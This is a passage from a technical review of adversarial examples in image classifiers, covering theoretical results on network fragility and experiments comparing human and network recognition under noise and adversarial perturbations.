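The linearity argument explains why a perturbation can move the score a long way, but not why the score starts close enough to zero for this to change the answer. Random weights are one reason. For a linear classifier with score w·x, the worst-case distance equals ‖x‖₂ · |cos φ|, where φ is the angle between the weights and the picture. If the weights are random, |cos φ| is around 1/√n, just as it is for random noise, so the distance is about ‖x‖₂/√n. A photograph with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 194, so its worst-case distance is about 0.5. Spread over the picture, that changes each pixel value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Random noise would have to be about √n times longer to change the answer, which is about the length of the photograph itself.

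The same calculation works for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = a₁s(w₁·x) + … + aₖs(wₖ·x)

where s is the activation function, such as the ReLU, and k is the number of hidden neurons, called the width. Scale the input to length √n, and draw the entries of each wᵢ with variance 1/n and each aᵢ with variance 1/k. Each w·x is then around 1. The output adds up k terms of size about 1/√k with random signs, so it is also around 1. The gradient adds up k vectors of length about 1/√k in nearly random directions, so its length is around 1 too. A step of length about 1 along the gradient can therefore reverse the sign of the output, although the input has length √n.

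The gradient is hard to analyze because it depends on the same random weights as the output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) handles this by splitting each weight vector into a part along the input and a part perpendicular to it. The numbers wᵢ·x depend only on the first part. Once they are fixed, the perpendicular part is still random, so the gradient behaves almost like a fresh random vector. Montanari and Wu also needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

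Daniely and Shacham proved the first theorem of this kind in 2020, for ReLU networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in networks with a single hidden layer (*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*). Montanari and Wu then removed the limits on width and allowed almost any activation function.

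All of these networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron has its own weight for every input to its layer. Most classic image classifiers are instead convolutional, and apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended the theory to convolutional networks by rotating the input. Each position in a picture has several values, called channels, and the proof applies the same rotation to the channels at every position. Rotating random first-layer weights in the same way does not change their probability distribution. With suitable activation functions, the rotated versions of an input split evenly between the two answers, and an isoperimetric inequality then implies that almost every version is close to one with the opposite answer. The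 proof does not show how to find the perturbation, and for some inputs the perturbation's length depends only on the number of channels, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a photograph with three colour channels.

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, brought the distance down to order ‖x‖₂/√n, where n counts all the input values. That is the best possible order, because a random linear classifier already needs a perturbation of that length. They also proved that a single gradient step finds such a perturbation with probability at least 0.95. Their proof sketch uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

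- The output is at most a constant A.
- The gradient at the input has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2A/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that region. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2A/C changes the output by at least 4A/3, enough to reverse its sign. The constants do not grow with the size of the picture.

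The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, so it covers smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself. The number of channels must not grow too fast from layer to layer, and every layer, including the input, needs enough of them. An ordinary colour photograph has too few, with only three. For 224 by 224 positions, the proof's probability bounds are informative only with more than 2,000 channels per layer. This condition may be needed only for the proof, since photographs are not obviously less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than inputs with more channels.

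A larger gap between theory and practice is that the theorems describe networks with random weights, which can't recognise anything and so give scores close to zero. Training pushes scores away from zero, but the theorems don't show whether it also makes the worst-case distance longer.

### Why training can favour a fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) identifies a setting in which training leads to a fragile network although a robust one exists. The networks use ReLUs, have one hidden layer and sort inputs into two classes. One example has n training inputs, half in each class, and each input has a single non-zero value of √n in a different position.

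Two networks, each with one hidden neuron per training input, classify all of these correctly with outputs of +1 or −1. In the robust network, a neuron responds only when its own input value exceeds √n/2, while in the fragile network it responds to any value above zero.

With n = 10,000, each input has length 100. A perturbation must have a length of at least 50 to change the robust network's answer, because smaller changes never reach the other neurons' thresholds. In the fragile network, the other 9,999 neurons are exactly at their thresholds. Raising the 5,000 values that belong to the opposite class by 0.02 each makes 5,000 neurons respond slightly, and together they cancel the correct neuron's output. This perturbation's length is only 1.4. Gaussian noise of length 50 would change the fragile network's answer in only about 0.03% of draws, because the neurons for the two classes mostly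 offset each other.

Training favours the fragile network because that network produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Once a network of this type classifies every training example correctly, further training with very small steps moves it towards a point that meets the standard conditions for minimising the total squared size of the weights while keeping every output at least 1 on the correct side. That point may not be the true minimum. Smaller weights go with a longer worst-case distance in a linear classifier, but the two can conflict in a network with a hidden layer.

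Vardi and colleagues proved that they do conflict when the training examples are few and nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose there are N examples of length √n, with a fair share in each class, and the inner product of any two is at most p in size. If

N ≤ (n + 1) / (3(p + 1))

then every network that satisfies those conditions is fragile. The attacker adds up all the training examples, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, and shrinks the sum to a length of order √(n/N). Subtracting this vector from the first class and adding it to the second changes the answer for every training example. The vector depends only on the training data, so it works against any such network trained on them, which is a possible reason for transfer. Yet a robust network with a worst-case distance of order √n also exists for these data.

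For random points with n = 10,000, the limit on N allows only about a dozen examples. A corollary permits larger training sets if few examples have an output of exactly 1, the smallest allowed. But in experiments with n up to 1,000 and as many as n^1.5 random examples, at least 92% of the examples had outputs close to the minimum. A single perturbation much shorter than √n still changed the answer for all of these, so the effect extends well beyond what the theorem or its corollary explains.

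Those experiments are also the clearest evidence that fragility does not require useful patterns in the data, because the labels were random. But they are far from ordinary practice. The networks had one hidden layer, training continued until the error function was below 10⁻³⁰, and the perturbations were tested only on training examples.

### Using only part of the difference between classes

A network could also be fragile because it ignores most of the differences between classes. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest known data point. Its simplest theorem covers n classes with one random Gaussian point each. With n = 10,000, the points are about 141 apart, so changing the nearest-point classifier's answer takes a perturbation of about 71.

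Suppose a linear network outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The weights for each class must be perpendicular to the other 9,999 points, which leaves only one direction available. A typical point has a length of 100, but only about 1 of that lies along this direction. The network classifies every point correctly using this small remainder, so a perturbation a few units long can change its answer. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. They argue that some of the features Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust may be such remainders of robust features, in which case removing them from the data would also remove information that a robust classifier needs.

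For networks in general, the worst-case distance can be estimated from the angle θ between the gradient of the difference between two class scores and the straight line to the nearest example of the other class. Moving along the straight line changes the score difference cos θ times as fast as moving along the gradient. If the gradient keeps roughly the same length, the attacker's path along it is therefore cos θ times as long as the straight path. In small ReLU networks with 17 inputs, the shortest perturbation found was 0.80, while the nearest-point classifier would tolerate 5.19. The ratio of the two, 0.155, is close to the measured cos θ of 0.153.

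This agreement mostly confirms the geometry, because the ratio must be close to cos θ whenever the boundary is nearly flat, whatever causes the angle. The theory's explanation for why cos θ is small applies only to linear networks with exact outputs and Gaussian data. The theorem for non-linear networks covers only very small steps, and it derives a small cos θ by assuming that the gradients and the difference between classes are unrelated random vectors. Gao and colleagues report similar agreement for networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, but the proofs do not cover those networks.

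### Leaving the region that contains the data

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Photographs fill only a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold, and training sets a classifier's answers only within that region. On this account, adversarial perturbations work because they push a picture out of it. In a linear classifier, for example, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. If a corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training picture, its weight stays at its random starting value, and an attacker can shift the classifier's output by brightening that pixel.

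This is hard to test on photographs, because nobody can say exactly where the region of valid photographs ends. Different lenses and file compression also alter photographs slightly, for example, so a slightly altered photograph may still be valid. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used artificial pictures instead. A program turned a list of 1,200 numbers into a curve and drew it as a 60 by 60 grey picture, and a network classified each picture by whether the curve crossed itself. The program could make unlimited pictures and compute the correct answer for each. An attacker who changed the list of numbers would always produce another valid curve, while one who changed the pixels could leave the region of valid pictures.

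A ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, trained on 66 million pictures of curves without repeats, got 98.75% of new pictures right. Pixel perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut its accuracy to 12.86%. When the attack instead changed the list of numbers that defines each curve, accuracy stayed at or above 94.8% at all nine attack strengths tested, with an answer counted as correct if it fitted the new curve. Restricting the attack to valid curves therefore removed more than 90% of the errors.

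The remaining errors were also easier to understand. About 6% of ordinary pictures lay very close to the true boundary, where a slight change to the curve would create or remove a crossing, but 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes did. Errors from the restricted attack also tended to lie closer to that boundary than typical pictures, and many looked ambiguous. Pixel perturbations, by contrast, fooled the network about equally often on easy and hard curves.

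The 90% figure makes the comparison between the two attacks look more exact than it is, because their sizes are measured in different units. A change to the list of numbers may redraw the whole curve, while a pixel perturbation faintly changes every part of the picture. Very large changes to the list even produced easier curves. The result shows that errors are rare among valid pictures, but it doesn't show how much harder they are to find there when the perturbations are the same size.

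Kindermans and Staats then widened the training region by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the training pictures. The noise has a length of about 4.8, so a pixel perturbation of 0.15 no longer moves a picture out of the region. Accuracy under that perturbation rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves.

The half-space formula offers a simpler explanation of that result. At σ = 0.08, a worst-case distance of 0.15 corresponds to a 3% error rate in noise. If the boundary is roughly flat, the pixel attack should therefore fail on any picture whose noisy copies the network misclassifies less than 3% of the time. Training on noise would then help because it reduces errors in noise, whether or not valid pictures form a thin region.

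### Random noise, larger networks and more data

The off-manifold account does not by itself explain why noise causes so few errors. Gaussian noise also moves a picture out of the data region, usually much further than an adversarial perturbation does, yet it causes far fewer errors. Even after noise training, adversarial perturbations did much more damage to the curve classifier than noise of equal length. Leaving the region may explain why some errors lie so close to the original picture, but the geometry of high dimensions is still needed to explain why noise rarely reaches them.

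By contrast, if feature compression works more generally as it does in Gao and colleagues' setting, fragile networks should also fall well short of the best possible accuracy in heavy noise. In that setting, the network and the nearest-point classifier both tolerate much larger random noise than adversarial perturbations, but the network tolerates only about 1/√n as much of each as the nearest-point classifier does.

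Training on noise hardly helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier but worked well for the curves, mostly because the attack on the digits was much larger relative to the noise. With ε = 0.25, the attack on 28 by 28 digits had an ℓ2 size of 7, which is 28 times σ, the noise level per pixel in training. The attack on the curves was less than twice the noise level. For a flat boundary, no achievable error rate in noise would guarantee that the boundary is 28σ away.

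Making the network larger should not help much under any of these explanations. In the random-weight theorems, the distance depends on n, not on the width. Montanari and Wu's proof ruled out the possibility that exponentially wide random-weight networks would be robust. Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons and found almost no change in the perturbation needed. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, but an attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate. Size can matter when networks are trained for robustness. A large enough network can keep its answer constant around each training example, which a linear classifier can't do, and Goodfellow and colleagues used 1,600 neurons per layer instead of 240 for adversarial training.

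The accounts differ more on the effect of training data. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed perturbation shrinks as √(n/N) as the number of examples N grows, up to the theorem's limit. Gao and colleagues proved that even 2ⁿ examples leave a linear network fragile if it must output exactly +1 or −1 on each. The off-manifold account predicts that more ordinary examples will improve accuracy without determining the network's outputs outside the data region. The curve classifier fits this prediction. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 89% with about 33,000 training pictures to 98.75% with 66 million, but it was still easy to fool.

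Examples from outside the region can help, but they have to cover a space that grows quickly with resolution. Kindermans and Staats repeated their experiment with 120 by 120 pictures, doubling the perturbation's length to 0.30 to keep the same average change per pixel. The noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.5%, lower than with the smaller pictures, even though the network without noise training was more accurate on clean pictures than before. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working as resolution increases, and it had already helped much less in Ford and colleagues' experiments.

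## How people and networks recognise objects in random noise

Networks have always withstood random noise better than adversarial perturbations of the same size, but they used to handle noise worse than people do. In the first careful comparisons, in 2017 and 2018, noise that barely affected people's accuracy cut that of leading photograph classifiers by half or more. The best networks now match or exceed human accuracy on noisy pictures, but they still tend to fail on different pictures than people do.

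### The first comparisons

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online and asked them to tell ten dog breeds apart. Participants first looked through 25 clean photographs of each breed, which they could consult again while answering. Each test picture first appeared at its heaviest distortion, either strong blur or Gaussian noise (σ of about 0.78). If a participant chose the wrong breed, the picture came back later with less distortion, and so on down to the clean version.

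Dodge and Karam retrained the last layers of three networks on the ten breeds, then ran the same test on them. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but people did far better on noisy and blurred ones. People still did clearly better after the networks were trained further on noisy or blurred pictures.

The test favoured people in some ways. It had no time limit, and a typical participant spent six seconds on a clean picture. Dodge and Karam also assumed that anyone who recognised a picture at one noise level would recognise it at every lower level, so a lucky guess at one level also counted as correct at all the lower ones. Someone who made a new random guess at each of the five levels would have had a 41% chance of being marked right at the lowest. A network that gave every noisy picture the same label would have been right only 10% of the time.

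A laboratory experiment from the same year avoided both problems. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, five observers saw each picture only once, at a single noise level, for a fifth of a second, and chose from 16 categories. The pictures were greyscale, with their contrast reduced to 30%. The noise changed each pixel value by a random amount distributed uniformly between −w and w. Its standard deviation is w/√3, or about 0.06 for w = 0.1. At 30% contrast, this noise is as strong relative to the picture as noise with σ = 0.19 would be at full contrast.

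| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | Width w that lowers accuracy to about 46% | Width w that lowers accuracy to about 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were more accurate than people on pictures without noise, but people tolerated about three to six times as much noise as the networks before their accuracy fell to the same level.

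These networks still withstood noise much better than adversarial perturbations. Even the noise that lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 46% had an ℓ2 size of about 13 on a 224 by 224 picture, while the adversarial perturbations that made ResNet-50 classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile had a size of at most 3.9.

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve distortions, using the networks ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better on low-contrast pictures, on pictures whose coarse and fine patterns had been shifted out of alignment, and on pictures in which the strengths of those patterns had been set to the average over all pictures. They were far better on uniform noise, blur, rotation, pictures reduced to their fine detail, and three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble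 a picture's local structure. Wichmann and Geirhos note that at one noise level people were still right 50–60% of the time, while all three networks were close to chance.

Practice with the distortion can't explain people's lead over the networks on eidolons. People have spent their lives looking through rain, snow and fog, but they are very unlikely to have seen eidolons outside a laboratory. At a medium strength of this distortion in the 2017 experiment, people got 75.3% of the pictures right and the networks averaged 38.3%.

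### Drifting towards a single answer

The networks also made different errors from people. At w = 0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of all pictures as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, although each of the 16 categories appeared equally often. VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog". People also made many errors at this noise level, but they kept using all 16 categories.

People and networks made fairly similar errors on clean pictures. For example, people sometimes mistook a cat for a dog, and networks often confused cars with trucks. Their errors diverged as the noise grew, even when the 2017 study compared them at noise levels where they were equally accurate.

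The categories that the networks favoured varied with the network and the distortion, and didn't match the category frequencies in the training data. The networks were therefore not naming the most common category from the past, as an observer who can't make out a picture might sensibly do. Their confidence didn't always fall as the pictures got worse, and at some of the higher noise levels it rose again.

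Geirhos and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from a ResNet-50. They drew a category at random according to the network's probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one, and adjusted the procedure until the answers were as varied as people's. At w = 0.1, this cut the network's accuracy to below 10%, while people scored 75%.

A classifier with flat boundaries could not drift towards one answer like this. Suppose it correctly labels a picture "cat" without noise. Uniform noise is symmetric, so however strong it is, at least half of all draws leave the "cat" score above the "bottle" score, and the classifier answers "bottle" at most half the time. AlexNet answered "bottle" to 92% of the pictures, so the noise itself must have activated features that raised its score for "bottle". The half-space formula works well when noise causes few errors, but it does not describe networks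 in noise this strong.

The 2017 study suggests that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. The networks would then use the graininess as evidence of what the object is, which fits their confident wrong answers. Dodge and Karam similarly suspect that networks rely on textures, which are hard to detect in noise. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

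### What training on noise teaches

Training a network on noise moves its nearest adversarial errors only slightly further away, but greatly improves its accuracy on noisy images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, at strengths from mild to severe. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on.

Dodge and Karam had found that networks still did worse than people after such training. The most likely reason the two studies differ is the amount of training data. Dodge and Karam had 250 training photographs of dogs, while Geirhos and colleagues used roughly 250,000 photographs, about a fifth of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also gave their human observers much less time.

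The skill did not carry over to other kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and it looks much like uniform noise to a person. Yet a network trained on either kind did little better than guessing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues did not measure people's accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons led them to expect similar accuracy on both.

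Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped networks recognise objects in a new kind of noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained each network on eight kinds of picture, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. The networks became accurate on all eight kinds but got only 11% to 14% right on the omitted noise. Guessing would have scored about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

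The specialised networks also stopped favouring one category. Their answers remained spread almost evenly across categories, even when the noise was so strong that they were often wrong. The bias therefore comes from unfamiliar noise and not simply from a lack of information in the picture. In 2018, networks could learn to disregard noise, but only the noise in their training data.

### How larger training sets closed the gap

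Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 trials from 90 observers on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared the results with those of 52 networks. The sets included sketches, silhouettes and most of the 2018 distortions. Standard networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so photographs still did clearly worse than people. But the best networks, trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures, now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, including uniform noise. No network came close to people on blurred pictures.

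The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. Vision transformers did better than convolutional networks when both were trained on a million pictures. But convolutional networks trained on many more pictures did better than a vision transformer trained on a million. One of them, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million pictures and beat people by a wide margin on average.

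Networks can also become more accurate in noise without training on it. Three networks trained with SimCLR did unusually well in uniform noise, although they had trained on ImageNet without added noise. SimCLR is a form of contrastive learning that crops, recolours and blurs its training pictures. Standard networks did just as well when the 2021 team trained them on pictures altered in the same way, so the benefit came from the alterations and not from SimCLR's way of learning without labels. By contrast, the more strongly a network had trained on adversarial perturbations, the worse it coped with random distortions.

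People again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and the 2021 team accepts that they might do better with more time.

Noise now does little harm to large models on some harder tasks as well. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on spatial and physical reasoning at four noise levels. Noise changed each model's accuracy far less than accuracy varied between models. The experiment didn't test people, so it can't show whether noise would have reduced their accuracy more or less.

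### Whether the networks had already met the noise

Noise in the training pictures could also explain these results. Many web pictures are grainy, blurred or badly compressed, so a network trained on hundreds of millions of them has probably already processed a lot of noise. It may do well because the test noise is familiar, as it was for the specialised networks of 2018, which did little better than guessing on unfamiliar noise.

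Li and colleagues raised this objection to ImageNet-C, a widely used test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression faults to ImageNet photographs. When they searched LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures used for training, they easily found examples of the same faults. That is why they built LAION-C from six more artificial distortions:

- *Mosaic* replaces each small tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
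- *Glitched* shifts strips of the picture sideways and displaces their colours.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as bent vertical line segments.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* pastes patches from other pictures over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes neighbouring squares of the picture much lighter or darker.

Li and colleagues checked in several ways that these distortions were unfamiliar. One was the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in a trained network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Networks' accuracy also varied much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, where many scored similarly high.

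A model may have low accuracy on distorted pictures because the distortion is unfamiliar or because it destroys the information needed to recognise the object. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer already trained on about two billion web pictures and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with the new distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after this further training, averaged over five distortion strengths. The last column compares the most accurate of the 58 vision models they tested with the most accurate of their 19 human participants, who completed 11,400 trials in all.

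| Distortion | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after it | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but the person was ahead at the highest strength |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |

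The large gains on most of the distortions show that the pictures contained a lot of information the transformer had not yet learned to use. The checkerboard seems to have been more familiar, since the transformer already scored 88.2% on it. The best models matched or beat the best person without this further training, whereas in 2018 people did better than the networks on most of the distortions that the networks had not trained on.

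Comparing the best model with the best person somewhat favours the models, because there were 58 models and only 19 people. People still did better than most of the models on the mosaic and glitched pictures. LAION-C shows that some current networks can cope with unfamiliar distortions. But it contains no random pixel noise, so it doesn't show that these networks could still recognise objects in noise if they hadn't trained on noisy pictures. To test that, researchers would have to remove noisy pictures from a web-scale collection and train a network on the rest.

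### Equal accuracy, different errors

A network that matches people's accuracy in noise may still get different pictures wrong. The 2021 comparison could measure this because several observers had classified the same pictures. On 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, networks had become more accurate than people, but the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. The other five sets contained sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People were still more accurate on these, and the similarity between networks' errors and people's was closely correlated with the networks' accuracy.

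Over all 17 sets, error consistency between people and the best network was only about half as high as between one person and another, and a gap remained in Klein and colleagues' reanalysis.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate while using different features, because ordinary photographs contain several clues to the same answer. A photograph of a cat usually shows both its outline and its fur, so a classifier can recognise the cat from either. Suppose noise hides the outline in one fifth of the pictures and the fur in a different fifth. A classifier that uses only outlines and another that uses only fur would both score 80%, but they would never fail on the same picture. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a real network, BagNet, that uses only small image patches and can't represent how they fit together into a shape. It still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and its errors resembled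 those of standard networks such as VGG-16.

Training data seem to strongly influence which clues a network uses. In the 2021 study, two very different networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, made similar errors after training on the same photographs. Two networks of identical design agreed much less if one had trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of it with the textures replaced. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, which would also help explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between them.

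More data alone did not make errors human-like, however. Noisy Student was one of the most accurate networks, but its error consistency with people was low. CLIP was trained on a similar number of pictures, 400 million with captions from the web, and its errors were among the most human-like. To test whether CLIP's advantage came from better labels, the team used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but the new network was no more robust than an ordinary one. Training a ResNet-50 with CLIP's own method also gave poor results on altered pictures, so the advantage seems to depend on a combination of the method and the network's design.

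### Which networks err most like people

Averages over many distortions can be misleading, because a given setting may barely affect people for one distortion and make pictures unrecognisable for another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets from 2021 and measured the difficulty of each distortion by its effect on people. They first converted each observer's accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The difficulty score is then

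Δ = (average on distorted pictures − average on clean pictures) / standard deviation on clean pictures

On clean pictures, the converted accuracies averaged 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. Any type of distortion, such as noise or blur, therefore scores about −3.7 if it lowers people's accuracy to 75% and about −7.6 if it lowers it to 50%.

The scores fell into four groups. In the easiest, people did about as well as on clean pictures, and in the hardest they were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest group because different people's errors no longer agreed. They compared 31 networks with people in the two middle groups, named "near" and "far" for their distance from normal human performance.

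Xu and colleagues measured agreement using error consistency and misclassification agreement. The second measures how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on pictures that both got wrong, again corrected for chance. They averaged the two measures and divided by the agreement between people on the same pictures, so a ratio of 1 would mean that a network agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

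| Type of network | Moderate difficulty ("near") | High difficulty ("far") |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, such as CLIP | More human-like than vision transformers | More human-like than convolutional networks |
| Convolutional networks | More human-like than vision transformers | Least human-like |
| Vision transformers | Least human-like | About as human-like as vision-language models |

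With uniform noise, one of the clearest cases, convolutional networks agreed well with people at moderate difficulty on which pictures were hard and which wrong answers to give, but vision transformers did not. At high difficulty, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave both texture and shape partly intact, so convolutional networks can give human-like answers while using different clues from people. When strong distortions remove fine detail, vision transformers may do better because they depend less on texture. This is an interpretation, since the experiment measured only answers, not the features used to reach them.

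Part of the convolutional networks' decline follows from their low accuracy. If people get half the pictures right and a network gets 6.25% right by guessing, error consistency cannot exceed 0.125, even if people also get right every picture the network does. But the convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement with people, which is measured only on pictures that both got wrong. A network that answers "bottle" to almost everything would rarely make the same mistakes as a person.

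Vision-language models had trained on far more pictures than most of the other networks, and with captions, so it is hard to attribute their advantage to their design. The comparison between convolutional networks and vision transformers is easier to interpret because nearly all of them had trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The vision transformers often had the highest accuracy on easy pictures, but their errors at moderate difficulty were the least like people's, so more accurate networks are not necessarily more human-like.

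At both levels of difficulty, none of the 31 networks matched people's errors on distorted pictures as closely as people matched each other's.

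## How people respond to adversarial perturbations

Researchers can't compute an adversarial perturbation directly against a person, so they compute it against a network and show people the result. Their experiments test three different things: whether people can see the change, whether it shifts their choices, and whether it makes them see a different object. A plainly visible change may still leave a dog looking like a dog. Another may shift a few choices in a hundred towards "cat" without anyone seeing a cat.

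In 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos proposed a strict definition of a human adversarial example. A person must name the original picture correctly, but see something else in the altered one and name it wrongly. The change must stay within a small limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of bananas with one of a crocodile. The method must also work on any picture. This excludes photographs that are already hard to recognise, ambiguous drawings such as the rabbit-duck, and visual illusions, which depend on a special figure.

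They also described an experiment that could refute their conjecture that no such examples exist for people. Participants would look straight at the altered banana images for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The conjecture would be refuted if they chose "crocodile" even though no pixel value had changed by more than 0.01. Experiments so far have used larger changes, shorter displays or a different question.

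### Whether people can see the change

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested whether people can see small perturbations. Participants saw two pictures in a row, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether they were identical. When the pictures differed by a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time on pairs of plainly different pictures, so they were paying attention. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, changes each color value by about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. People might detect it more often if they could compare the pictures side by side for longer.

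People's failure to respond to very faint adversarial perturbations may reveal little about how they recognise objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary monitor, and that the eye may not register others. A network receives the exact pixel values, so neither limit applies to it. Experimenters testing whether these patterns affect human recognition therefore often make them strong enough to see.

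### Very brief displays

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 32 out of 255 (their ℓ∞ size), which was enough for people to notice. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because one that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input increasingly from the centre to the edges, to imitate the eye.

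The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast noise patterns. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The short display made people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small additional effect could show up in their answers.

A visible perturbation may cause errors simply by degrading the picture. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version has the same size and the same kind of texture, so it should degrade the picture about as much, but its patterns no longer line up with the parts of the object they were computed for. The upright perturbations fooled two networks that hadn't been used to compute them between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer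 than 1.5% of pictures.

People also made more errors with the upright version than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in the error rate (95% confidence interval), based on the same data. Accuracy was lower with the upright version in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one person's results for one pair of categories.

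The flipped control separates the effect of a perturbation's structure from that of general image degradation, but it can't show how the structure causes errors. For example, a perturbation that obscures a dog's muzzle would cause errors even if it added nothing cat-like, and turning it upside down would move it to a less important part of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues found signs of this when they gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. People still erred on 13.5% of pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones.

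Another condition in the 2018 experiment avoids the problem. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", for a picture that belonged to neither, such as an aeroplane. Elsayed and colleagues had perturbed the picture towards one of the two. People chose the intended class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, which hiding part of the aeroplane would not explain. The perturbations, slightly larger here at 40 steps, therefore contained some information about the intended class that people could use. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

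These results don't show that people mistake one object for another in ordinary viewing. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations that generally don't change the answer of someone with unlimited time. Wichmann and Geirhos add that the two categories were always similar, and that the pictures were large enough to extend well into peripheral vision, which is less sharp. They consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect, but don't think the experiment tests whether a perturbation can make people mistake bananas for a crocodile.

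### Longer viewing and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments without a time limit, using perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. Two altered versions of the same picture stayed on the screen until the participant chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions plainly showed the same object, so participants couldn't use that object to choose between them. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

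| The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected from guessing | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
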